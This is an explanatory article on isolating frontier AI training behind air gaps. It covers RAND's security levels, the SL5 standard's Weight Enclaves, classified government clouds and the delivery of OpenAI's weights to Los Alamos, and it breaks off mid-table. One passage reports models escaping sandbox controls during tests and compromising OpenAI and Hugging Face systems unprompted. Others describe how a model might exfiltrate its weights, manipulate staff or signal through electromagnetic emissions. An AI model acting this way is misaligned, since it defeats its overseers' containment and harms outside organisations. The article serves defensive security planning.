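# Air-gapping frontier AI training and whether it is practical

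## What an air gap is and what it would protect in AI training

An air gap is the physical separation of a computer or network from every other network. Militaries and intelligence agencies use air gaps for their most sensitive systems. Data can still enter and leave such a system, but a person has to carry it across, typically on a disk or a USB drive.

Frontier training is the development of the most capable AI models of the day. Whether it could move behind an air gap has become a practical question because finished models are valuable enough for governments to want to steal, and because models can now break into other computers. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that it had stopped giving its frontier models live internet access during training, but that complete isolation was not yet feasible.

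### The definition

In the standard American definition, an air gap is an interface between two systems that are "not connected physically" and where "any logical connection is not automated", meaning that data crosses "only manually, under human control". The definition comes from CNSSI 4009, the US government's glossary for national security systems. The *Glossary* of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which draws partly on CNSSI 4009, uses the same wording, as does *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020) from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

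The ban on physical connections means that a hacker in another country has no cable or switch through which to send traffic. Read literally, though, the wording leaves out radio, so a laptop with no cable but with its Wi-Fi turned on might pass, even though in practice a wireless link counts as a connection. Members of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body that sets rules for website certificates, ran into this problem in 2022. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, quotes a colleague's suggestion to add the words "or wirelessly".

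The ban on automated transfer addresses the logical connection that can remain after the cables are removed. Two systems that swap files by disk are still logically connected, because information from one regularly reaches the other. If a robotic disk changer handled the swap and nobody decided what went across, the disk would work as a slow network cable, and malicious software could travel on it just as freely. A person handling the transfer can inspect, delay or refuse it, but can also be careless or corrupt, and the definition still allows someone to carry in an infected USB drive by hand.

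An air gap separates two systems, so a network can be air-gapped from the internet and still be large and carry heavy traffic internally. Air-gapping would otherwise be unworkable for AI training.

### Weaker arrangements that share the name

Commercial usage is much looser. TechTarget's *air gapping* includes "logical air gaps", in which encryption and access rules separate systems on the same network. IBM's *What is an air gap?* adds a cloud version and rates both as less secure than physical separation. Danielson's *What is Air Gap Security?* (2025) includes logical isolation in its definition. Separation by software alone does not meet the CNSSI definition. When an AI company announces that it has "isolated" its training, the word could therefore refer to any of four weaker arrangements.

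A private network behind a firewall is the most familiar arrangement that falls short of an air gap. The firewall checks traffic against a set of rules and drops whatever they forbid, but the network is still physically connected to the outside, and permitted traffic crosses automatically. An attacker who steals an employee's password or finds a flaw in the firewall's software may be able to get in from anywhere in the world.

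A one-way link, or data diode, gives a much stronger guarantee. Its hardware can send data in only one direction, for example because one end has a light source and the other has only a sensor, so no software flaw can reverse the flow. However, data still flows automatically over a physical connection. A diode pointing inward keeps secrets in but lets malicious files through, and one pointing outward does the opposite.

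A sandbox is a restricted software environment in which a model can run code without (in theory) touching the rest of the machine. The computer underneath often has a network connection, so the isolation depends on the software having no exploitable flaw. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models got around isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests run with reduced safeguards. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had instructed them to target it.

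A network that blocks only outbound traffic usually does so with a software rule, rather than a hardware diode that lets data flow only inward. The rule stops machines inside from opening connections to the outside, but outsiders can still connect in. Data can then leave in the replies that most ordinary internet protocols need. The rule also doesn't stop poisoned files or malicious code from coming in.

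### What goes into a training run and what comes out

A training run turns data into a model. Staff collect text, computer code, images and other material, much of it from the public web, then filter it and convert it into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. RAND, a nonprofit research organization in the US, cited figures for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023: a rumored 10 terabytes or more of training data, thousands of processor-years of computation and a reported cost of $78 million (RAND, 2024). Current runs are far larger. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), puts the growth in computation for frontier training at roughly fivefold per year.

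The computation runs on thousands of specialized chips in a data center, each handling part of the model or part of the data. At every step, the model predicts the next token in many passages of text, and the software measures the errors. The chips then pool their results over a fast internal network and make a small correction to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. These steps repeat for weeks or months. All the traffic between chips can stay inside an air gap.

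The work around the chips is harder to isolate. Engineers repeatedly change the training code to fix bugs, work around failed hardware or try better settings, and they rely on outside software to do so. The system regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the parameters and the state of the training run, so that a crash does not erase weeks of progress. In a later phase, the model practices tasks such as programming or web research, and the software reinforces the behavior that worked. When training ends, the company copies the learned parameters, usually called weights, to the servers that answer customers' requests.

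Model weights are large compared with most secrets. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter. RAND also put frontier models in the terabyte range and considered their size an advantage for the defender, because such a large transfer is easier to notice or block. The advantage is smaller against someone with physical access, since a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, and smaller still if copies are stored carelessly. Thiergart (2025), a co-lead of an industry task force on AI security, mentioned in the talk *Security* that some weights were still on researchers' laptops.

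### What isolation might prevent

Thiergart named four dangers: theft of weights, theft of training methods, sabotage, and loss of control over the model. Each requires data to move in a different way, so an air gap does not help equally with all four.

An air gap protects most directly against theft of a model's weights, because stealing them requires moving a large amount of data out of the network. A thief who has the weights avoids the cost of training and needs only enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also undo the safety training, as Thiergart pointed out.

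Training methods can also leak, sometimes in very little data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported that better methods halved the computation needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Methods are therefore valuable to steal, and a stolen method can improve several generations of models, whereas stolen weights give the thief only one model. Participants in the team's workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An air gap stops an outsider from copying the code over the internet, but it doesn't stop an engineer from remembering the idea and repeating it outside work.

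An attacker might sabotage a training run by planting poisoned examples in the data, tampering with a software library, or altering hardware before delivery, either to weaken the model or to give it a hidden behavior. Thiergart warned that even covert sabotage with a gradual effect, which is very hard to detect, could set a developer back substantially. If it happened just as AI systems were taking over AI research, she added, the developer might never catch up. An air gap partially protects against sabotage. It keeps out attackers who would log in and change things remotely, but the run still needs outside data and software, and any delivery can bring the attack in.

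A model that hacks outside systems generally needs traffic in both directions, because it has to send commands and read the responses. Copying its own weights out requires only outbound traffic, as any theft of weights does. A true air gap blocks both kinds of attack, unless the model finds an unknown route or manipulates a person into carrying something across. Thiergart recommended treating advanced models as a new type of insider threat. She thought strong containment could gain time, but that no design could contain a superhuman system indefinitely.

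*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for an air-gapped AI network, also lists a model's outputs among the things to protect, because a competitor can train its own model on them (distillation). An air gap around training cannot protect against this once the company sells access to the finished model.

### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

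How much protection makes sense depends on who is attacking. The usual terms for describing this come from RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which drew on interviews with about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the resources behind them and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class each should stop.

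| Level | Attacks it should stop | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
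| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100, from varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The SL3 row groups disgruntled employees with criminal gangs. An employee has far less money and skill than a gang but starts with access to the systems, and RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a comparable investment. States can do more than their listed budgets suggest, because intelligence agencies reuse tools and infrastructure from earlier operations and so spend relatively little on each additional target. RAND also makes weaker claims about the higher levels. It says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers.

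Complete isolation appears at the top of this scale. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes isolated storage for the weights and hardware limits on how fast data can leave. At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in production use. RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, which is probably the strongest reason to consider an air gap. It also judged in 2024 that SL5 was not then possible and that reaching it would likely take help from national security agencies.

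An air gap is one of many SL5 measures, along with supervised access for everyone, strict limits on hardware and software suppliers, and eight independent layers of security. RAND counted 38 ways to steal model weights. Some of them, such as bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate, start with a person rather than a network. The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

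AI companies are still well short of the level at which RAND calls for an isolated network. In May 2025 Thiergart personally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who placed both companies at or just below SL3. The two estimates rest on different evidence, so comparing them reveals little about how much security improved in between.

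Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a reasonable complaint about their precision, but Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report supports a similar conclusion. According to Faisal, Anthropic placed sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using previously unknown software flaws, outside the scope of its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, met that standard of security.

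## Proposed designs for isolating frontier AI training

The published designs for isolated training networks mostly build on the SL5 benchmark in RAND's 2024 report. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for air-gapped data centers in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Sella Nevo, the RAND report's first author, proposed a government program in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025). The most detailed design is the SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in 2026 as a preliminary version 0.1. AI companies at or below SL3 are far from being able to train a model on an isolated network.

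The proposals agree that at least some frontier AI work will eventually need an air gap, but they are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate studies would provide. Aschenbrenner admitted he had no background in classified security and called RAND's report the best public resource on the subject. Thiergart and colleagues took the name SL5 and their description of the attacker from RAND.

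### How much each proposal would isolate

RAND expected training, and any research that needs direct access to the weights, to take place on a "completely isolated network". Staff would have to use that network on site. Several people would have to approve anything that left, including paper documents, and no more than 50 gigabytes of data could leave in a month. Engineers could not plug in an outside device to diagnose a failure in an important system, however long the outage lasted.

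For the production copies that it exempted from isolation, RAND suggested storing the weights in tamperproof devices modeled on hardware security modules, which guard the encryption keys that much of the internet relies on. Such a device could run the model and fine-tune it within limits, but would have no function for outputting the weights. If the initial training could not happen inside these devices, staff would load the finished weights into one on the isolated network and then carry the device out. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind.

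Aschenbrenner wanted air gaps around the data centers that run finished models as well as those that train them. He expected companies to have far more chips for running models than for training them, and to come under pressure to use those chips for automated AI research. A thief could then steal the weights from whichever site had the weaker protection. He also wanted physical security comparable to that of the most secure military bases, researchers working in SCIFs (rooms that the US government accredits for highly classified information), and several people to sign off before any code could run. He did not explain how a fully air-gapped data center would serve paying customers.

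Aschenbrenner believed only a government could provide this much protection. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably still steal the weights despite an all-out private effort to protect them, if it made this its top priority. The expert thought it would take something close to a government project to reduce the probability to single digits. One anonymous estimate is weak evidence, although it is consistent with RAND's view of SL5.

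Aschenbrenner also answered the objection that strict security would slow American companies down. He argued that a 10 percent slowdown might hurt one company in competition with the others, but that the country would be better off keeping 90 percent of its pace than losing its whole lead to theft. These figures are illustrative, and the comparison assumes that rivals would steal everything without strict security and nothing with it. The choice would be harder if theft were only partial or the slowdown were much larger than 10 percent.

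Nevo proposed a narrower use of air gaps, as one of several access controls. They would apply to "the most flexible types of access to highly sensitive materials", such as a researcher running arbitrary code on a model's weights. Other staff could use vetted software interfaces that limit how much data they can extract.

Nevo wanted the US government to develop the ability to reach SL5, but not necessarily to use it immediately. The government would start with a feasibility study and then fund small pilot facilities that run models but do not pretrain them. In an emergency, a pilot facility could also house a model that turned out, after training, to need much stronger protection. Full-scale facilities would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, much as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories.

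Nevo argues for public funding because AI companies bear only part of the harm when someone compromises their systems. If a foreign state planted a backdoor for use in wartime, for example, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer. A company that invested heavily in security on its own would also fall behind competitors that did not.

### The SL5 Network and the Weight Enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 standard as an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls. An overlay lists only what an organization must add or change, so companies that already follow the catalog can see what else SL5 would require. Version 0.1 covers only the measures that take years to prepare.

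The standard has attracted some attention from the people who would have to apply it, but this does not amount to adoption. Its acknowledgments list senior security officers at OpenAI and Anthropic as contributors, with a note that this does not imply endorsement. NIST (2026) scheduled a talk by Thiergart on the standard at a workshop on AI data center security, alongside a RAND talk on SL3.

The design is an air-gapped network with zones inside it that are more isolated. The outer part, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any external network and no public-facing systems. It supports model development, training and the company's internal use of its models. A company that wanted to sell access to a protected model would have to do so from outside the SL5 Network, under rules that the standard does not yet provide.

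The SL5 Network can span several data centers and remote offices, connected by encrypted links. Traffic on each link passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data.

The zones inside the network are the Weight Enclaves. They hold "covered models", which are models the company considers capable enough to need SL5 protection. All work that directly touches these models' weights takes place in an enclave, including training, running and fine-tuning the models, and interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings. Each enclave has to fit within a single facility, and no network may directly connect one enclave to another.

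Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave. The signature lets a chip check that nobody has altered the code since its approval. Hardware at the enclave's boundary also limits how fast data can leave. This limit works even when nobody notices the theft, because an attacker who controlled every computer in the enclave would still have to extract the weights through a connection too slow to make the attempt worthwhile.

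The cap relies on the weights being much larger than the outputs researchers legitimately need. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a company would need different controls if that stopped being true. Some experts RAND interviewed considered output limits extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate research.

### Following an experiment through the zones

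Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a new fine-tuning method makes her company's best model better at finding software bugs. She works in the San Francisco office, which has to meet the same physical standards as the data center because it has access to the SL5 Network. She leaves her phone outside and enters through a pair of interlocking doors. The room has no windows that open and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

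The staffing rules require at least two authorized people to be present at all times, and they allow only staff at the highest of the standard's five vetting levels, meant for custodians of the weights, to be there without an escort. A custodian must continuously accompany any researcher at a lower level, and the company must log everything she does. Read literally, the rule means that an office of a hundred researchers would need either many custodians or many escorts. This could be one of the most expensive requirements in the draft.

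A researcher writes her code on the wider SL5 Network, outside the enclaves. If she needs a new set of bug reports from the public web, the files first go to a physically separate staging area for screening. She then tries her method on a smaller, lower-risk model. At this stage her code does not need a full human review, as long as it runs on a physical or virtual machine with limited privileges.

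Thiergart and colleagues included this freedom largely for AI models that design and run their own experiments. A covered model would stay in its enclave and send out code, or a high-level plan for less capable models to carry out. The experiment would run outside the enclave, where mistakes or malicious code could not reach the weights directly.

The method works on the small model, so the researcher wants to try it on the large one. Her code now has to pass testing designed with state attackers in mind, and then the company signs it. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, have to authorize work on the weights. Once the code is in the enclave, she cannot open an interactive session to inspect a variable or change a line. If the program crashes because of a mistyped file name, she has to correct it outside the enclave and have the new version tested and signed.

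Thiergart and colleagues set no target for how long that cycle should take. She might lose a few minutes if automated tests handled most of it, or days if every correction waited for a human reviewer. Productivity probably depends more on this delay than on the air gap itself, because she doesn't use the internet at this stage of her work.

When the run finishes, its results have to leave through the capped connection. A score on test problems takes up almost no space. The model's full answers take up more, especially with long intermediate reasoning, so software in the enclave might remove the reasoning before sending the answers out. Detailed recordings of the model's internal activity could be far too large to send. To study them, a researcher would have to write an analysis program, get it signed and run it inside the enclave, then send out only its results.

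The newly trained weights stay in the enclave. If colleagues at another data center need a copy, staff have to carry it there on encrypted physical media, because a file that large would exceed the cap.

### Shielded rooms and secure chips

Network rules do not stop someone from listening to a computer's electrical emissions or opening up a chip. Thiergart and colleagues start their building design from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier. Shielding blocks radio signals, and power conditioning keeps outsiders from learning about the computation by measuring the electricity supply.

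In the enclaves, the racks that process covered models need their own shielding. It must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. The proposal gives two reasons for this requirement. Foreign intelligence agencies can extract information from stray emissions, and an advanced model might be able to vary its computer's emissions to send a message.

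AI chips, or accelerators, normally sit in a server whose main processor manages their work, so an attacker who takes over the server may be able to read the chips' memory. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that deny the server access to that memory and encrypt everything they send to one another. The accelerators should also resist physical tampering, because the data has to be unencrypted while they compute on it.

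Commercial chips do not yet provide all of this. According to the standard, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the server's processor, and commercial suppliers do not design against physical attacks.

Signed code is also vulnerable to what the standard calls a composition attack, in which an attacker takes operations that the company has approved individually and runs them in an order that leaks the weights. The standard describes two possible defenses. The chip's built-in software could refuse any sequence of operations that the company had not approved. Alternatively, programmers could merge many small operations into a few larger ones and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or in combination. The second approach does not require the chipmaker's cooperation but makes the software harder to write.

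### The threat model and the timetable

Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard against the most capable attackers in RAND's classification, who can spend up to $1 billion on an operation. They mainly had in mind an AI company close to automating its own research. They cite OpenAI's expectation that it would have automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its next generation.

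At that point, they argue, a frontier model would be worth more for the research it does inside the company than for the answers the company sells to customers. A foreign state would have a strong reason to steal it, or to sabotage it so that a rival could not benefit. Isolation would also be easier to tolerate, since a model used mainly by its own developer needs less connection to the outside world.

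Version 0.1 contains no measures specifically for misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, although many defenses against spies should also work against such models. Aschenbrenner put more weight on this danger and saw an air-gapped cluster as the sensible place to build and test a model that might escape control.

The SL5 Task Force, which produced the standard, began work in March 2025. When Thiergart described it that May, it had around 40 members and hoped to give American companies the option of SL5 within three years. By the time of the standard, its technical group alone had 100 people and the target was 2028 or 2029, when a company should be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, gives a range of three to six months. The institute is a nonprofit whose chief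 executive co-leads the task force.

Six months would be enough only if the buildings, chips and staff were already in place. Radio shielding is best built into a facility from the start, and companies need time to recruit and vet staff. Chips take years to develop, and their security features have to be in the design before tapeout, when the chipmaker sends the finished design to the factory. A customer that asks for these features later has to wait for another generation of chips.

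A company that wants the option therefore has to pay for many of the SL5 measures before knowing whether it will use them. Nevo argued that developing the tools would not in itself slow AI progress. That seems right for research into chips and software, but it is less obviously true of the facilities. Money and construction capacity used for a shielded data center are not available for an ordinary one, so even unused security could leave a company with less computing power.

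The Institute for Security and Technology warns that on the current path, AI will probably reach the thresholds for automated research before anyone achieves SL5. The models that the standard is chiefly meant to protect would then spend their first months or years under weaker security. The SL5 team is still building prototypes of mock data centers in coordination with frontier AI companies and is aiming for 2028, according to a profile on the website of MATS, a research training program in AI safety.

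### Encrypted links and other open questions

The SL5 Network meets the strict definition of an air gap only if all its offices, data centers and long-distance links count as one system. A cable from San Francisco to a data center in another state runs far outside the company's premises, and data crosses it automatically. If someone tapped the cable, the data would be protected by encryption and its keys, not by the absence of a connection. RAND's isolated network is stricter in this respect because people have to travel to the machines.

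Thiergart and colleagues also describe the Weight Enclaves as air-gapped, but the term fits less well here because code and requests enter an enclave from the wider SL5 Network, and results leave through a managed connection. The cap makes stealing the weights through this connection very slow.

The draft questions whether any long-distance link can be secure against a state, even with several encryption devices in series. Government agencies and their contractors can use devices that the National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard, but an AI company working alone cannot. The draft also requires hardened and alarmed conduits for all enclave traffic that leaves a shielded area. This is feasible between neighboring buildings but would be very hard over hundreds of miles, and the draft does not make clear how the rule applies to results sent to a distant office.

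If the links prove unsafe, researchers might have to move to the data center, and training one model across several sites could become impractical. The draft offers only one workaround, which it describes as speculative. Staff would carry training updates between sites on physical media once a day.

Even at a single site, the design has other possible weaknesses. Screening may not reliably catch malicious content in incoming data, since the authors consider the best current methods insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A private company may also be unable to vet its staff well enough without the government's legal powers. The standard lets a company's own security chief certify its facilities, whereas a real SCIF needs government accreditation, and the authors are unsure how much assurance self-certification provides.

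Thiergart and colleagues discuss what to order early, but they do not yet know whether suitable chips will be available in time or how low the bandwidth caps should be. They also have not settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, or how much secure areas must avoid sharing power and cooling. An architect would need most of those answers before drawing plans, so a company that started building now would risk having to rebuild later.

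## Classified networks and air-gapped government clouds as working models

The isolated network in the SL5 standard is largely a private version of networks the US government already has. Military and intelligence agencies have kept their secrets on separate networks for decades, and commercial cloud companies have run data centers for that work since 2014. Some of those data centers now offer advanced AI models, but AI companies first trained these models on their own commercial systems. The government's experience is therefore much better evidence about using a model in isolation than about training one.

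### SIPRNet and JWICS

The US government classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, by how much harm its release could do. SIPRNet (the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network) carries information up to secret, mainly for the military. JWICS (the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System) carries top-secret intelligence. Both use the internet's protocols, so they offer familiar email, websites and search engines, but their users can't reach the public internet. Someone who works at every level may have three computers on one desk.

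Both networks span the world, largely over cables that also carry other traffic. Suppose an analyst at an American base in Germany sends a file to the Pentagon over SIPRNet. The file travels through a protected cable to an encryption device that the National Security Agency (NSA) has certified. The device encrypts each packet of data, including the addresses of the two computers, and adds an outer address that identifies only the matching device at the Pentagon. The packet can then travel over ordinary commercial fiber to that device, which decrypts it and passes it on. Someone who tapped the fiber would learn how much traffic was flowing and when, but could not read it. An intruder also could not easily send anything into the network, because the devices discard packets that lack valid encryption.

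SIPRNet falls short of a strict air gap for the same reason as the SL5 Network's long-distance links, although people often call networks like it air-gapped. The SL5 requirement for two encryption devices on each link resembles the NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified program, which lets agencies protect classified information with two independent layers of commercial encryption.

A worldwide network is vulnerable because it connects so many rooms and people. In 2008, malware from a USB drive infected classified US military networks. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from SIPRNet and gave them to WikiLeaks. Manning had authorized access, so encrypting the network's links could not prevent the leak. An AI company would have far fewer users to watch than the military does.

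### What accreditation requires

Before a government agency can use a room for classified intelligence, an accrediting official must review the construction plans and approve the finished room under ICD 705, the directive that governs SCIFs. *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, the part of the SL5 standard that adapts these rules for AI companies, summarizes the requirements beyond solid walls and radio shielding. The walls must muffle sound well enough that nobody outside can follow a conversation, and sensors must cover every entrance and detect movement inside.

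Guards have to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if staff lock the classified material in approved containers when they leave, and within 5 minutes if the material stays out. Staff can't lock a running server in a safe, so a data center would presumably need the 5-minute response.

Clouds go through a separate process. The Defense Department grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, and Impact Level 6, the highest grade, covers information up to secret. At that level, the provider must use infrastructure separate from its commercial cloud, connect it only to classified networks, and employ staff with security clearances. The Defense Information Systems Agency grants the provider a provisional authorization, but each customer still has to approve its own system. Top-secret clouds need approval from the intelligence community instead.

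This process suits systems that change slowly, because officials approve a particular configuration and significant changes can require another review. A company that changes its training code every day would need approval that covered those changes in advance, much as the SL5 standard is meant to do with automated testing and signed code.

### Commercial clouds for classified work

Amazon says it opened the first air-gapped commercial cloud for classified work, its Top Secret-East region, in 2014. A region is a group of data centers that customers use as one service. Amazon added a Secret region in 2017, and Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025) describes another, Secret-West, which the company promoted partly for AI work. Customers connect to these regions from their own classified networks and rent computing power much as they would from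 the public cloud. They can run finished models there and build or adapt their own with the tools provided, but Amazon has not announced that anyone has trained a frontier model from scratch in one of these regions.

Defense contractors gained direct access to Amazon's classified cloud in mid-2026, when the company opened AWS Secret Cloud for Industry. Before that, they generally had to build their own classified computer rooms. Amazon says they can now connect an existing secure site to its Secret-East region by a private line and set up a new environment in days, instead of waiting months for hardware. The service has a provisional authorization at Impact Level 6, and its first user was the weapons maker Northrop Grumman. Amazon lists generative AI among the available tools but describes the service as a place to run classified work in general. For an AI company, the most relevant part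 is probably that several firms can share the cost of one accredited data center.

Nuclear weapons data has its own legal category, Restricted Data, which ordinary secret clouds may not be able to hold. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, announced a cloud for this data that Amazon had helped build. The agency plans to use it for its first projects in the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up research with AI (NNSA, 2026).

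Microsoft's early service for US intelligence agencies shows how limited an isolated model could be. In May 2024 the company told Bloomberg that it had spent 18 months putting GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection. The model was already trained, and Microsoft kept it static, so it could read the files that users gave it but did not learn from them. A model that learned from those files might have revealed one analyst's secrets to another who lacked permission to see them.

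With Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, an agency runs racks of Google-supported equipment in its own building without ever connecting them to Google or the internet. Staff bring in updates as files. Google announced in 2025 that the product was authorized for secret and top-secret work and could run its Gemini models. These models, too, are already trained. Their valuable weights sit in a building that Google does not control, so Google has to rely on the customer's guards and on technical protection in the machines.

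Two projects from the summer of 2026 come closer to training. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a system that lets agencies train Nvidia's Nemotron models further on their own data and keep the resulting weights. The agencies are adapting the models, since Nvidia has already done the expensive initial training. Security is also easier at the start, because anyone can download Nemotron and so nobody needs to guard the weights on the way in. After training on classified files, the weights may contain secrets and need the same protection as the files.

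CoreWeave, which rents chips to leading AI companies, plans to put its cloud platform inside accredited SCIFs with the defense contractor Leidos. According to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026), Leidos will handle accreditation and security architecture, and the main obstacle is clearance rather than the supply of chips. The customers are intelligence and defense agencies, which need a place to use AI on their own classified data. The companies have not announced plans to train a frontier model there, but of these projects, this one would bring classified facilities closest to having the equipment that AI companies use for training.

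Most of these services protect the customer's data from outsiders, including the company that supplied the AI. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), from MIT's defense research center, Lincoln Laboratory, makes the usual argument for them. It warns that a cloud provider can see everything its clients ask, and cites the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT. A company training a frontier model mainly needs to protect the model, since much of its training data is public. The same walls and encryption can serve both purposes, but an agency can keep its results inside permanently, whereas an AI company usually wants to sell access to its model.

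### How OpenAI's weights reached Los Alamos

The best-documented case of a leading AI company's model entering a classified system is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In January 2025 the laboratory agreed to install OpenAI's models on Venado, a supercomputer it had built the year before. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* lists Microsoft as a partner and specifies o1 "or another o-series model", a series of reasoning models that work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Los Alamos planned from the outset to move Venado to a classified network and share it with the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

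The laboratory's August 2025 announcement describes the machine and its purpose but not the delivery. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* describes the delivery, drawing on a reporter's visit in January 2026. In May 2025, OpenAI representatives arrived at Los Alamos under armed escort, carrying the weights of o3, a newer model than o1, in locked metal briefcases. The weights were then loaded onto Venado.

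The guards were presumably there mainly to protect OpenAI's property, since the briefcases held a commercial secret and nothing in them had yet touched the government's data. Carrying the weights by hand also made practical sense because Los Alamos's computers have no connection to the wider internet, but replacing the model with a newer one requires another delivery. Neither account explains how staff checked the files for tampering or what protects the weights on the machine from copying.

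The two accounts differ slightly on what happened next. According to Vox, scientists used the model for a wide range of research until August, when the laboratory moved Venado to the secure network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said in its August 28 announcement that the move happened "earlier this year" and described o3 as running there afterward. If Vox has the order right, OpenAI delivered the weights before the machine became classified, so the installation is weaker evidence that a model can be brought into a working classified system.

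Once on the classified network, Venado could work on problems such as how plutonium ages. Its users, some at Livermore in California, ask questions from their desktop computers, much as they would with ChatGPT. The questions and answers presumably travel over encrypted links like those of SIPRNet. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." Los Alamos has since reported growing use of the models on its website.

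The laboratory also separates data within its closed system. Vox's reporter saw a robotic library of magnetic tapes holding nuclear data so sensitive that staff keep it off any accessible network. The Weight Enclaves in the SL5 standard use a similar idea.

Although the laboratory had planned for isolation, the move cut off a number of research projects that had been using Venado. According to Vox, this was a major reason for ordering two more supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. NNSA (2026) chose Hewlett Packard Enterprise to build both with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. An AI company that isolated its main training cluster might likewise need a second, connected cluster for work that could not move.

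Writing new AI software inside the classified network was harder than installing a finished model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes Terrier, a chatbot that searches more than two million documents about nuclear weapons. Its developers had to work within the network's constraints and ensure that users saw only the files they had clearance and a reason to read. Terrier uses language models to summarize documents and find relevant passages, so the project did not involve training a large model. A frontier training run would probably be much harder than building a search tool under these conditions, although an AI company could design its network around the task.

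Sharing a site with nuclear secrets also creates a new risk. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that a spy who broke in to steal commercial AI secrets could also obtain information related to nuclear weapons. This concern applies most to proposals to develop frontier AI at the national laboratories. It applies less to Nevo's plan, which uses the laboratories as a model for ownership and management and does not require AI to share buildings with weapons work.

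### El Capitan and the size of a frontier campus

Venado has 2,560 chips suited to AI, each combining an Nvidia accelerator with a general-purpose processor. That is plenty for running a model, since each accelerator has roughly 96 gigabytes of fast memory and about a dozen could hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Training a model takes far more computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Venado would need about eight months to do that many at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, a typical figure for large training runs.

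The largest classified computer that the US has publicly acknowledged is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore. It has 44,544 AMD accelerated processors, uses about 30 megawatts of electricity and simulates nuclear weapons. It would take an estimated two weeks to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. If computation for frontier training has grown fivefold per year, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported, a 2026 model would need about 625 times as much as GPT-4, and El Capitan would take more than 20 years to train it.

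Electricity is a cruder measure than computing speed, but developers publish it more often, and it allows a comparison with commercial projects.

| System or project | Main purpose | Power |
|---|---|---|
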